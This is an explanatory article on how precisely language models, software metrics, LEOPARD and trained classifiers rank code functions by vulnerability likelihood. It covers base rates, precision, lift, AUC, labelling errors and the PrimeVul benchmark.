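# How precisely language models rank functions by the likelihood that they contain a vulnerability

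## What it means to rank functions by vulnerability likelihood

Ranking functions by vulnerability likelihood means ordering a program's functions so that those most likely to contain a security flaw come first. A function is a named block of code that takes inputs, does one job and usually returns a result. Large programs have many functions. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Flaw Detection in Software Programs* (2020) counts more than 530,000 in version 5.1 of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel now has over 40 million lines of code, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*.

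Nobody closely inspects every function in a large program. A human auditor has limited hours. A fuzzer, a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs to try to crash it, uses machine time, and an AI agent that reads files and runs tools over many steps costs money for every function it investigates. So a first step that takes less time and money (screening) has to select the functions for deep analysis. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system built this way. It lists the functions that a fuzzer's inputs can reach, which typically cuts thousands of candidates to a more manageable set, and then has language models score and rank the remaining functions.

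Ranking functions by vulnerability likelihood is closest to what Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) call prediction in their review, *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*. Prediction means judging whether a component is likely to contain a vulnerability. They distinguish it from detection, which determines whether a given piece of code has a flaw, and from prioritization, which determines which vulnerabilities to deal with first. The distinction matters because most published measurements come from detection tests, and a model that is good at detection may not be good at ranking.

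### What makes a function vulnerable

*Software Vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines the term as a flaw, glitch or weakness in code that an attacker could exploit. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) add that exploiting it must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a bug with no security impact does not count. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record.

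*An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, CVE-2017-7597, in a function of about 25 lines from LibTIFF, a library for reading TIFF images. The function reads two whole numbers from the image file and divides one by the other. It checks whether the numerator is zero but not whether the denominator is, so an image crafted with a zero denominator may crash the program that opens it.

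Nearly all the labels in this field come from security fixes, which are commits (recorded changes to the code) that repair a vulnerability. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Dataset builders collect these commits and look up which functions each one changed. They label the old version of a changed function "vulnerable", and they label the new version and any functions the commit didn't change "not vulnerable".

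This way of labeling functions takes little work, but it can mark functions as vulnerable that were never at fault, because a fix can change those too. The place that developers repair may also differ from the place where the program misbehaves. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) uses the repaired code as its target because defenders have to change that code. A "not vulnerable" label means only that nobody has reported a flaw in the function yet.

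This last point makes the base rate, the share of all functions that are vulnerable, hard to determine. *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?* (2016) extracted 233,903 functions from the Linux kernel and linked 1,170 of them, or 0.5%, to CVEs reported between 1999 and 2015. Guo and colleagues give one vulnerability in 500 functions as an example for code by experienced developers. Such counts omit undiscovered vulnerabilities, and the Linux count pools many years of reports, so they indicate little more than the base rate's order of magnitude.

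### Verdicts, scores and orderings

A model can assess a set of functions in three ways, which published results often don't clearly distinguish. It can give each function a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is vulnerable, give each function a numerical score (such as a probability between 0 and 1), or produce an ordering of the functions from most to least suspicious.

With a threshold, the model flags every function that scores above it. Guo and colleagues give 0.5 as the usual threshold, though one can also try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on a separate set of functions and keep whichever works best. Sorting the functions by score ranks them instead. One can't recover this ranking from the flags, which only split the functions into two groups. If the model flags 5,000 functions, the flags don't help a reviewer choose which to open first.

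Suppose a model scores four functions at 0.97, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.91, and only the first is vulnerable. The model ranks them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it flags all four, which doesn't distinguish the vulnerable function from the others. Raising the threshold to 0.96 makes every verdict correct without changing the model.

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested how often six open models ranked a vulnerable function above its fixed version, using 1,000 such pairs and counting ties as coin flips. The models' written verdicts ranked the vulnerable version higher 50 to 57% of the time, and the probability each model gave to "yes" over "no" did so 45 to 55% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, reached 81 to 82%. Poor verdicts therefore don't prove that a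 model has no usable information. But training the probe required labelled examples, and ordering two versions of one function is a different task from ranking all the functions in a program.

### From recall and false positives to precision

Take a program with 100,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable. The base rate is 0.05%, a tenth of the Linux figure. A model flags 80% of the vulnerable functions; that share is its recall. It also wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is its false positive rate. The functions then fall out like this:

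| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 4,998 | 94,952 | 99,950 |
| Total | 5,038 | 94,962 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. Here it is 40 out of 5,038, or 0.8%. Someone checking the flagged functions would find about 125 false alarms for each vulnerable one.

The general formula takes two steps. In a program of N functions, the number of true alarms is recall × base rate × N, and the number of false alarms is false positive rate × (1 − base rate) × N. Precision is the true alarms divided by all the alarms, and N cancels:

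precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The same relation is easier to use in odds, which compare the chance of something with the chance of its opposite. Divide precision by (1 − precision) and the common denominator disappears:

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / false positive rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

Recall divided by the false positive rate is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable. In the example, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so a flag raises the odds from 1:1,999 to 16:1,999, or about 1:125.

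Cutting false alarms tenfold raises precision about as much as having ten times as many vulnerable functions. If the false positive rate were 0.5%, the limit that Ding and colleagues set for their benchmark PrimeVul, and recall stayed at 80%, the example's precision would rise to 7.4%. It would also rise to 7.4% with the original false positive rate and 500 vulnerable functions instead of 50. With 50 vulnerable functions, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.04% for half of the flagged functions to be vulnerable.

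The 5% false positive rate in the example is lower than some recent tests have found. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, gave single functions to six leading models and measured false positive rates between 15 and 46%. These results call for a little caution because the researchers were promoting their own specialised model, which came out best. One of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall of 92% and a false positive rate of 43%. It flagged 103 of the 150 functions, and because about half the functions in that set were vulnerable, its precision was roughly 70%. With the same two rates in the 100,000-function program, it would flag about 43,000 functions to catch 46 of the 50 flaws, a precision of 0.1%. Precision measured on a balanced test set therefore has to be recalculated for the proportion of vulnerable functions in a real code base.

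Precision is low in these examples partly because flaws are so rare. Lift corrects for this by dividing precision by the base rate, which gives how many times better the selection is than random choice. The example model has a lift of about 16, and Sonnet 4.6 has a lift of about 2. A model can be far better than chance even when almost all the functions it selects are false alarms.

### Why accuracy, F1 and the area under the curve can mislead

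Accuracy is the share of functions that a model classifies correctly. The example model scores 95%. A model that never flags a function finds no vulnerabilities but scores 99.95%. On PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues found models with 97% accuracy and F1 scores between 2% and 6%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low. In the example it is 1.6%, so the problem is at least visible. On balanced test sets, though, F1 can be high even for a model that doesn't distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that a model that flags every function in such a set has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, a score that would be respectable in many papers. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that F1 across 42 combinations of model and benchmark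 varied mainly with how readily the model flagged functions.

Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold for flagging a function as vulnerable. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable function scores higher than a randomly chosen non-vulnerable one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

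The AUC measures ordering, which is what the task needs, but it does not depend on the base rate. If the scores of vulnerable and clean functions each followed a bell curve of the same width, the example model would have an AUC of about 0.96, which most people would call excellent. A clean function would still outrank a vulnerable one 4% of the time, so the average vulnerable function would rank below about 4,000 of the 99,950 clean functions. Published AUCs can be much lower. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) reports 0.63 for CodeT5P, a model trained on code, on a test set with 1,019 vulnerable and 5,032 benign functions. That set was meant to be realistically imbalanced, but 17% of its functions were vulnerable.

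For an agent that can open only a small part of the program, the most relevant measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked functions that are vulnerable. It can be much higher than the precision among all flagged functions. Under the same bell curves, about 13% of the example's top 100 functions would be vulnerable, compared with 0.8% of all flagged functions. But precision at k depends entirely on which functions rank at the very top. If 100 clean functions ranked above everything else in the program, precision at 100 would fall to zero, and the AUC would drop by no more than 0.001.

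A top-k result also needs a comparison with random order. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) tested a search system on 75 known CVEs. The system scored the vulnerable function in only 18 of them, and it placed 16 of those 18 in the top 25 of their project's list. The median list had only 60 functions, and random order would have put about 11 of the 18 in the top 25.

### Near chance on tests, thousands of flaws in practice

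Language models, including recent ones, have performed poorly in tests on single functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, and 37 did not clearly outperform a rule that flags each function at random with the same fixed probability. Claude Opus 4.8 was not among the 37, but it labelled both versions correctly in only 18% of pairs. Giving a system the whole project has not always helped either. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that about 92% of one detector's warnings about null pointers were false, though that detector ran on the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

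AI systems have been finding many real flaws. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software on its public disclosure dashboard as of November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its bottleneck is human capacity to validate the findings.

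The 94.2% precision and the near-chance test results measure different things. The tests score a quick verdict on an isolated function. The 94.2% is the precision of finished reports, written after a system had investigated the code. It covers only the roughly one-sixth of candidates checked by human reviewers, who prioritized those rated critical or high-severity. It doesn't measure how many functions the models opened and abandoned along the way. The success could come from choosing the right functions to investigate or from investigating nearly all of them and checking the results well. Only the first would be evidence that a language model can rank functions precisely.

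## Studies of software metrics and past defects

Long before language models could read code, software engineers tried to predict where bugs would occur using counts, such as the number of lines in a file or the number of times people had edited it. They call these counts software metrics and the practice defect prediction. In the 2000s, researchers began asking whether they could use the same metrics to find security flaws.

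Vulnerabilities are harder to predict than ordinary bugs because they are much rarer and less well recorded. Walden, Stuckman and Scandariato point out in *Predicting Vulnerable Components* (2014) that users report the bugs they run into, whereas attackers who find a vulnerability often keep it secret.

Nearly all of this research is retrospective. Researchers take a program in which they know only some of the flaws, withhold some of those from a model and check how many of the withheld flaws it finds.

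### Why counts might track vulnerabilities

Size is the simplest signal. More lines give a programmer more chances to make a mistake. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, each of which programmers must understand and test. It equals one more than the number of loops and decisions. Code churn is the number of lines that developers added, changed or deleted over some period. Developers have had less time to find and fix mistakes in code that is still changing. Developer activity covers how many people edited the code and who they were. *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) suggests that when engineers leave a company, it loses their knowledge of the components they worked on.

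The libraries that a file imports indicate what the file does, and some tasks, such as running scripts from untrusted web pages, are riskier than others. Word frequencies, which are counts of how often each name or keyword occurs in a file, carry some of the same information because the words include the names of the functions that the file calls.

These signals overlap a lot. A long file tends to have more branches, and more people edit it more often. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how closely each metric's ordering of Windows Vista components matched their ordering by number of vulnerabilities, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Edit frequency scored 0.29, lines of code and complexity 0.28 each, the number of departed engineers 0.27 and churn 0.25. These correlations are all weak, and none is much stronger than the others. Zimmermann and colleagues also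 cite a stronger-looking result by Meneely and Williams, who found that files in Red Hat's Linux kernel changed by at least nine developers were 16 times as likely as other files to contain a vulnerability. But such files are probably also longer and edited more often than most.

### Mozilla, Windows Vista and three PHP applications

In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether imports and function calls could predict which components of the Mozilla browser project were vulnerable. Each component was either a single file or a source file with its matching header file. Security fixes had touched 424 of the 10,452 components, or 4%. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups, on two-thirds of the components and tested it on the rest, using 40 random splits. With function calls as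 input, 70% of the components it flagged were vulnerable, a lift of about 17. With imports as input, it caught 45% of the vulnerable components. Some imports were strong signs of vulnerability. For example, 13 of the 14 components that imported the header nsNodeUtils.h had needed a security fix.

Neuhaus and colleagues also ranked components by their predicted number of vulnerabilities. With function calls as input, the top 30 contained 82% as many vulnerabilities as the best possible choice of 30. This measure gives a higher score than recall would, because each test set had about 141 vulnerable components and even a perfect list of 30 would have left out most of them.

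The Vista study used a much larger unit, the compiled binary, which is a program or library file built from many source files. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on five groups of metrics and flagged every binary with a predicted probability of at least 0.5. Median precision reached 67% for three of the groups, but recall was only about 20% even with all the metrics combined. Despite the low recall, the top-ranked binary was vulnerable 63 to 84% of the time, depending on the metrics, and 42 to 62% of the top ten were vulnerable. Replacing the metrics with a list of each binary's dependencies raised median recall to 40%, at a precision of 60%.

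These precisions are much higher than any in the function-level tests, but they apply to much larger units of code. Windows binaries often exceed a million lines, so even a correct flag leaves a lot of code to read. Larger units also have higher base rates. If one function in 2,000 is vulnerable and the flaws are distributed at random, a file with 100 functions has about a 5% chance of containing at least one. When researchers repeated the Windows work on source files, precision fell below 50% and recall stayed below 20%.

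Walden and colleagues worked on files too, in three web applications written in the language PHP. They compared metrics with word frequencies, using the same type of classifier for both. Word frequencies did somewhat better:

| Application | Vulnerable files | Recall | Files flagged | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal | 62 of 202 (30.7%) | 80.5% | 43.3% | 57.1% | 1.9 |
| phpMyAdmin | 27 of 322 (8.4%) | 73.7% | 43.4% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
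| Moodle | 24 of 2,942 (0.8%) | 80.0% | 28.7% | 2.3% | 2.8 |

Precision ranged from 57% in Drupal to 2% in Moodle, yet the Moodle model had the highest lift. Drupal's lift could not exceed 3.3, because almost a third of its files were vulnerable. With metrics instead of words, the lift was between 1.6 and 2.2. In *Combining Software Metrics and Text Features for Vulnerable File Prediction*, Zhang, Lo and colleagues (2015) trained six classifiers on metrics and words, and a further one on their outputs. F1 was on average 47% higher than the best earlier results on the same applications, and the highest F1 was 0.683.

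Walden and colleagues found that models trained on one application generally performed poorly when tested on another. The best result came from a metrics model trained on Drupal, which found 70% of Moodle's vulnerable files by flagging 36% of all Moodle files. On phpMyAdmin, the same model flagged 49% of the files to find 66% of the vulnerable ones, a lift of only 1.3. One possible reason is that the applications had different kinds of flaws, with script injection into web pages most common in phpMyAdmin and faulty permission checks most common in Moodle.

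### Predicting later flaws from earlier ones

All three studies split their data at random, which probably makes their published figures optimistic. In practice, someone training a model knows only the vulnerabilities reported so far. In the PHP data, the median vulnerability stayed in the code for 871 days. Anyone training a model during that time would have had to label the affected files clean, whereas a random split uses the correct labels, which were known only later.

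Neuhaus and colleagues collected some data on later security fixes, though they used it to make a different point. They rejected the security folklore that components with past vulnerabilities will have more of them, because 292 components had appeared in only one security advisory and 132 in two or more. Of the 149 components that received security fixes over roughly the next six months, 81 had already had such a fix and 68 had not. They concluded that past reports are a poor predictor because they miss too many of the components that later need fixes.

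Past fixes did very well as a ranking signal, though. About 19% of the 424 previously fixed components needed another fix, compared with 0.7% of the remaining 10,000 or so. A list of every previously fixed component would have contained 4% of all components and 54% of those that soon needed a fix. Some of this may be because researchers who find one flaw in a component have a reason to search it again. Component size probably contributes too. Few of the trained models in this literature have matched this result on flaws discovered later.

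### LEOPARD: ranking functions without training

Du, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *LEOPARD*, avoided the problem of training labels by not training a model at all. They also worked on individual functions in C and C++ programs, which makes their results much closer to what an agent choosing functions would need. Their system, LEOPARD, makes its selection in four steps:

1. For each function, add up the cyclomatic complexity, the number of loops, the number of nested loops and the deepest level of loop nesting.
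2. Put functions with exactly the same total into the same bin.
3. Within each bin, rank the functions by the sum of eleven "vulnerability metrics". These count such things as parameters, operations on pointers (variables that hold memory addresses), nested conditions and "if" statements with no "else".
4. Take the top function from every bin, then the top two, then the top three, and stop when the selection reaches the desired share of the program. Functions with tied scores go in together.

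A function with a cyclomatic complexity of 4, two loops, one nested loop and a nesting level of 2 has a total of 9, so it is ranked only against other functions that total 9. Ranking within bins helps find flaws in simple functions. The two totals tend to rise together, so a single ranking would put the most complicated functions at the top and miss those flaws.

Adding raw counts is crude because one large count can outweigh the other ten metrics. A function with 40 pointer operations, for example, gets 40 points for them. Du and colleagues weighted the metrics equally because they doubted that any one weighting would work well for every project.

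The evaluation of LEOPARD used 11 projects with 600,825 functions, of which 698 had needed changes to fix known CVEs. Selecting 20% of the functions covered 74.0% of the vulnerable ones on average. That average gives every project equal weight, so libxslt, with five vulnerable functions, counts as much as Linux, with 256. Pooling all 698 functions lowers coverage to about 69%, and for Linux alone it was 59.6%.

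The Linux results are the most informative for a large code base. Version 4.12.8 had 488,960 functions, so about 1 in 1,910 was vulnerable. From the coverage that LEOPARD achieved at each size of selection, one can work out the precision:

| Share selected | Functions | Vulnerable functions found | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24,448 | about 64 (24.9%) | 1 in 384 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 48,896 | about 100 (38.9%) | 1 in 491 | 3.9 |
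| 20% | 97,792 | about 153 (59.6%) | 1 in 641 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 488,960 | 256 | 1 in 1,910 | 1.0 |

With a lift of 5, a reviewer finds known vulnerable functions five times as often as by random choice, but still has to open 384 functions for each one. The base rate here is about a tenth of the 0.5% in the #ifdef study's earlier kernel count. That count pooled 16 years of reports, whereas Du and colleagues counted only flaws reported for one version between its release and July 2018. They also left out 32 Linux CVEs, mostly because they couldn't tie them to changes in particular functions, so some functions counted as false alarms may be vulnerable.

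Existing bug-finding tools did worse. Cppcheck, a program that scans source code for suspicious patterns, raised 3,864 alarms in Linux, none of them in a function known to be vulnerable.

LEOPARD missed some vulnerabilities because they were logic errors that its metrics don't reflect. It missed others because the important calculation, such as a complicated memory offset, happened in a separate function, so the vulnerable function looked harmless by itself.

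Du and colleagues gave an experienced reviewer LEOPARD's top 128 functions in FFmpeg, a program for handling audio and video. The reviewer picked the 13 that belonged to a module with a history of vulnerabilities and found a previously unknown division by zero within a day. For the PHP language itself, they aimed a fuzzer at functions from LEOPARD's top 500 and found six new vulnerabilities in six hours. It's hard to tell how much the metrics helped, because in both cases an expert first narrowed the list using information that LEOPARD didn't use, and the study didn't include an expert working from another list for comparison.

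### Sorting by length

Du and colleagues also compared LEOPARD with the simplest ranking imaginable, which puts the longest function first. They tested four machine-learning methods too, all of which used the same 15 metrics and trained on ten projects to rank the functions of the eleventh. Naive Bayes and support vector classification caught far fewer vulnerable functions than random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many small decision trees. The table leaves out the two weak methods and gives the average share of vulnerable functions that the others caught:

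| Method | Top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | 29.2% | 48.7% | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Longest first | 34.3% | 47.9% | 63.7% | 78.2% |
| Random forest | 25.8% | 37.7% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Gradient boosting | 22.1% | 39.3% | 60.9% | 73.0% |

Ranking functions by length worked better than random forests and gradient boosting at every selection size shown. It also worked better than LEOPARD in the top 5%, where anyone with a limited budget would draw a short list.

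The small size of some projects may partly explain that last result. In two of the smaller ones, LibTIFF and libxslt, LEOPARD scored zero in the top 5%. Five percent of libxslt is 33 functions, but every project had at least 56 bins, so LEOPARD couldn't take one function from each bin without exceeding the limit. LibTIFF, where 5% is 70 functions, may have had the same problem. Without these two projects, LEOPARD's average would be 35.7%, though the average for length would change too. LEOPARD's bins therefore seem to help with long lists but have no proven advantage for short ones.

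Random order is too easy a baseline for a language model that ranks a whole program. The model should also have to beat a sort by length, which takes almost no computation. At the rates Dahiya and colleagues measured, Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts have a lift of only about 2, while sorting by length caught 78% of vulnerable functions in the top 30%, a lift of 2.6. The comparison is loose because the functions come from different datasets and the selections differ in size, but it gives no sign that quick verdicts from a leading model are much better than counting lines. Length is mostly not an issue in tests like Cichoń and Dmitruk's, which compare a vulnerable function with its fixed version, because the two versions are usually about the same length.

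### Counting lines instead of functions

A drawback of sorting by length is that long functions take longer to read. Linux 4.12.8 has about 17.1 million lines of code, or at most 35 per function on average. If the longest 5% of its functions averaged 200 lines, a reviewer who inspected them would read about 29% of all the code.

Effort-aware measures try to account for how much code a reviewer has to read. Recall at 20% of lines is the share of vulnerable functions that a reviewer finds by working down the ranking until they have read 20% of the program's code. Shin, Meneely and colleagues addressed a similar concern in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (2011), which aimed to help security experts decide where to look. According to Walden and colleagues, the study's evaluation included an imagined inspection that measured how much less code the experts would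 have to read.

LEOPARD compares more favourably with longest-first selection when the selected code is measured in lines. When each method selected 20% of the functions, LEOPARD's selection contained 13.8% less code and covered more of the vulnerable functions. Du and colleagues do not report the difference in code size for the top 5%.

Counting only lines creates the opposite bias, favoring rankings full of tiny functions, which are quick to read but still take time to open and understand in context. An AI agent may have to trace a ten-line function's callers before it can judge the function, so the number of lines can be a poor guide to the effort required.

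A second effort-aware measure is the number of false alarms before the first hit, which measures how discouraging the start of a list is. If the roughly 64 vulnerable functions in LEOPARD's top 5% of Linux were randomly ordered within that selection, a reviewer would go through about 375 clean functions on average before reaching the first vulnerable one. A good ordering could shorten that considerably, but a reviewer might well give up before reaching a vulnerable function.

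### Function names alone

A function's name may be the easiest signal to obtain. A name such as "read_input" suggests that the function handles data from outside the program, where many attacks begin. Li and colleagues trained a neural network called LAVDNN on about 16,500 function names, roughly half of them from vulnerable functions, and reported F2 scores above 0.9. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall.

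In *Featherweight Assisted Vulnerability Discovery*, Binkley, Moonen and Isaacman (2022) tested the network on independently labelled functions from real projects. Its F2 fell from 0.9 to 0.29 on LibTIFF and 0.08 on FFmpeg. Based on the counts in their dataset, flagging every function regardless of its name would have scored higher, at about 0.42 and 0.17. A low F2 doesn't rule out a useful ranking, however.

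Binkley and colleagues' own method replaces the neural network with word counts. It splits each function's name into words, adding points to a word each time it appears in the name of a vulnerable function and subtracting points each time it appears in the name of a harmless one. It then flags functions whose names contain a large enough share of high-scoring "dangerous" words. They found that words alone accounted for a significant part of the network's ability to classify functions, and that their method needed far less training data. A classifier can evidently classify some functions correctly from superficial features, without analysing what the code does.

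Words were most useful where the vocabulary was uniform, as it tends to be within a single project. Binkley and colleagues therefore suggest training a model on the names of functions that were previously vulnerable in a mature project, then using it as a first filter for that project.

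## Classifiers trained on labelled functions

Metrics and word lists count features that a researcher chose in advance, whereas a neural network takes the code itself as input, and training on labelled examples determines which features affect its output. Between 2018 and 2022, these networks scored so highly that vulnerability detection looked nearly solved, but scores fell sharply on cleaner and more realistic data. Models tested on that data still rank functions far better than chance, though perhaps not for the right reasons.

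### How the training works

The software splits a function's text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A neural network then transforms these lists through layers of arithmetic that use millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the function is vulnerable.

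Before training, this estimate is meaningless. During training, the software compares it with the function's label and computes a loss, which is larger the worse the estimate is. Guo and colleagues give the usual formula, known as cross-entropy. If p is the estimated probability, the loss is −log(p) for a vulnerable function and −log(1 − p) for any other. A vulnerable function with an estimate of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with an estimate of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The software adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the average loss, and goes through the whole training set several times.

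Labelled vulnerabilities are scarce, so most newer classifiers start from a code language model, a network already trained to predict missing or upcoming tokens in large amounts of unlabelled code. Researchers add a new final layer and continue training the network on labelled functions, which is called fine-tuning. Two common starting points, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, each have 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating fix reversal* that CodeBERT reads only the first 510 tokens of a function, so a flaw after that point can't affect its estimate.

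Every function counts equally toward the average loss, and almost all functions are harmless. If 3% of the training functions are vulnerable, a network can get a fairly low loss by giving every function an estimated probability of about 0.03. Trained networks therefore tend to give low estimates and flag few functions at the usual threshold of 0.5. This lowers recall and F1 but doesn't necessarily change how the functions are ranked.

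### From VulDeePecker to LineVul

*VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) began this line of work with a system that classifies "code gadgets", which are smaller than functions. Each gadget consists of the lines of code related to the inputs of a library function call, such as a call that copies memory. The system replaces most names with generic ones like VAR1, then passes the lines to a neural network that processes them forwards and backwards. The dataset had 61,638 gadgets, 17,725 of them vulnerable. Many came from a government collection that includes artificial test programs. VulDeePecker's precision was 86.9% and its F1 was 85.4%. It also found four flaws in real products that the vendors had fixed but that had no entry in the national vulnerability database.

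Devign (Zhou et al., 2019) represents a whole function as a graph. Each node is a piece of code, and links connect related pieces, such as the line that sets a variable and a later line that uses it. The network repeatedly updates each node from its neighbours, so two related lines can influence each other even if they are far apart in the text. Devign achieved an F1 of 73% on functions from FFmpeg and the hardware emulator QEMU. About 45% of those functions were labelled vulnerable, which is far higher than the share in any real program.

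*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested these two systems and two others on more realistic data. Its dataset, ReVeal, was built from security fixes in the Chromium browser and the Debian version of Linux, and 9% of its 18,169 functions were vulnerable. With their original training, the detectors' F1 was on average 73% below the published scores. After retraining on realistic data, it was still 54% below. VulDeePecker's precision on ReVeal was 11.1% with its original training and 17.7% after retraining.

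One reason for the drop was that 67% of the samples in VulDeePecker's original data were duplicates. VulDeePecker replaces names with generic ones, which can make code from different places identical. A network that memorized its training data would have done well on such a test. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues also examined which parts of a function most affected a detector's verdict. In one example, a detector correctly flagged a function because of two lines unrelated to the flaw. Their detector, also named ReVeal, uses a graph like Devign's and a training set rebalanced between the two classes. It reached a precision of 30.9% and a recall of 60.9% on the new data, a lift of about 3.4.

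LineVul (2022) is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned on BigVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from 348 open-source projects. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original experiment and got a precision of 96% and a recall of 84%. It then ran LineVul on its own dataset, Real-Vul, which includes the complete code of ten projects. The test portion of Real-Vul has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others. Recall was 90%, but precision was 1%, with 114,629 false alarms.

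Part of that fall occurred because vulnerable functions are rarer in Real-Vul, where 0.12% of test functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with about 5.5% of functions in BigVul. If LineVul had kept the same recall and false positive rate, this lower base rate would have cut its precision from 96% to about 33%. The rest of the fall suggests that LineVul was much worse at recognizing harmless code outside BigVul.

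A precision of 1% is still a lift of about 7, but that figure is unreliable. Real-Vul's vulnerable functions come from BigVul, so LineVul had probably seen many of them in training. The published results are also inconsistent, because a recall of 90% and an accuracy of 89% on such data would require an AUC of at least 0.8, but the published AUC is 0.58. Retraining LineVul on Real-Vul didn't resolve this. It found no vulnerable functions when it trained on all the functions, and had a recall of 99% and a precision of 11% when it trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable ones.

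### Wrong labels, copies and leaks from the future

Ding and colleagues took 50 functions labelled "vulnerable" from each of several datasets. Three of the researchers voted on whether each function was actually vulnerable, using the commit, the CVE description and the developers' discussions. Only 24% of the sampled labels from Devign were correct. For BigVul, they cite 25% from an earlier audit by Chen and colleagues.

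Many of the mislabelled functions didn't contain the flaw but were changed in the fix, for example because they call the flawed function or because the fix tidied their spacing. Devign's data also included many "security" commits that didn't fix a vulnerability, even though people had checked them.

LineVul's 96% precision on BigVul therefore means only that 96% of the functions it flagged were labelled vulnerable. If three-quarters of those labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, only about a quarter of the flagged functions were actually vulnerable. The model may have learned to recognize functions that developers change in security commits.

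Ding and colleagues also found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in the dataset CVEfixes, and 12.7% of those in BigVul, were exact copies of training functions. Some identical functions in BigVul had opposite labels.

Splitting the data at random causes a subtler leak. A model can train on a function's fixed version from 2019 and then be tested on the vulnerable version from 2018. Developers also often fix the same mistake in several functions in one commit, and a random split can put some of those functions in the training set and the others in the test set.

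### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

PrimeVul was their attempt to fix these problems. They merged BigVul, CVEfixes and two similar datasets, CrossVul and DiverseVul, and left out Devign's data. They then stripped the spaces and line breaks from every function so that they could detect copies that differed only in layout, and they removed the duplicates. A function counts as vulnerable only if it meets at least one of two rules:

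- It is the only function that a security commit changed.
- The flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue based on CVE records, names the function. Naming the file is also enough if the commit changed no other function in that file.

In samples of 50, the first rule's labels were correct 86% of the time and the second's 92%. Samples this small can be off by about ten points, but both rules' labels are clearly more accurate than BigVul's. The rules probably also skew the dataset toward simple flaws, because a vulnerability that needed repairs in many functions will often satisfy neither.

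As in the older datasets, the benign functions are fixed versions of the vulnerable functions and unchanged functions from the same commits. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions from 755 projects. Ding and colleagues sorted them by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. They put all functions from the same commit in the same set.

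### Scores on PrimeVul

The F1 of StarCoder2, a code language model with 7 billion parameters, depended heavily on the data used to train and test it. When trained and tested on BigVul, the model had an F1 of 68.26%. That same trained model had an F1 of only 3.09% on PrimeVul's test set, and retraining on PrimeVul raised this to 18.05%.

A model can have a good F1 and still raise many false alarms, so Ding and colleagues propose the Vulnerability Detection Score instead. It is the share of vulnerable functions that a model misses when the threshold is set so that at most 0.5% of benign functions score above it. Lower is better, and random scores would miss 99.5%. All five models they trained on PrimeVul missed about 90%.

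The first of two attempts to improve UniXcoder weighted errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily in the loss, because PrimeVul has about 32 benign functions for each vulnerable one. One setting raised F1 from 21.43% to 24.49%, but the miss rate stayed near 90%. The extra weight presumably raised the estimates for all functions, which pushes more of them over the 0.5 threshold without improving their order much.

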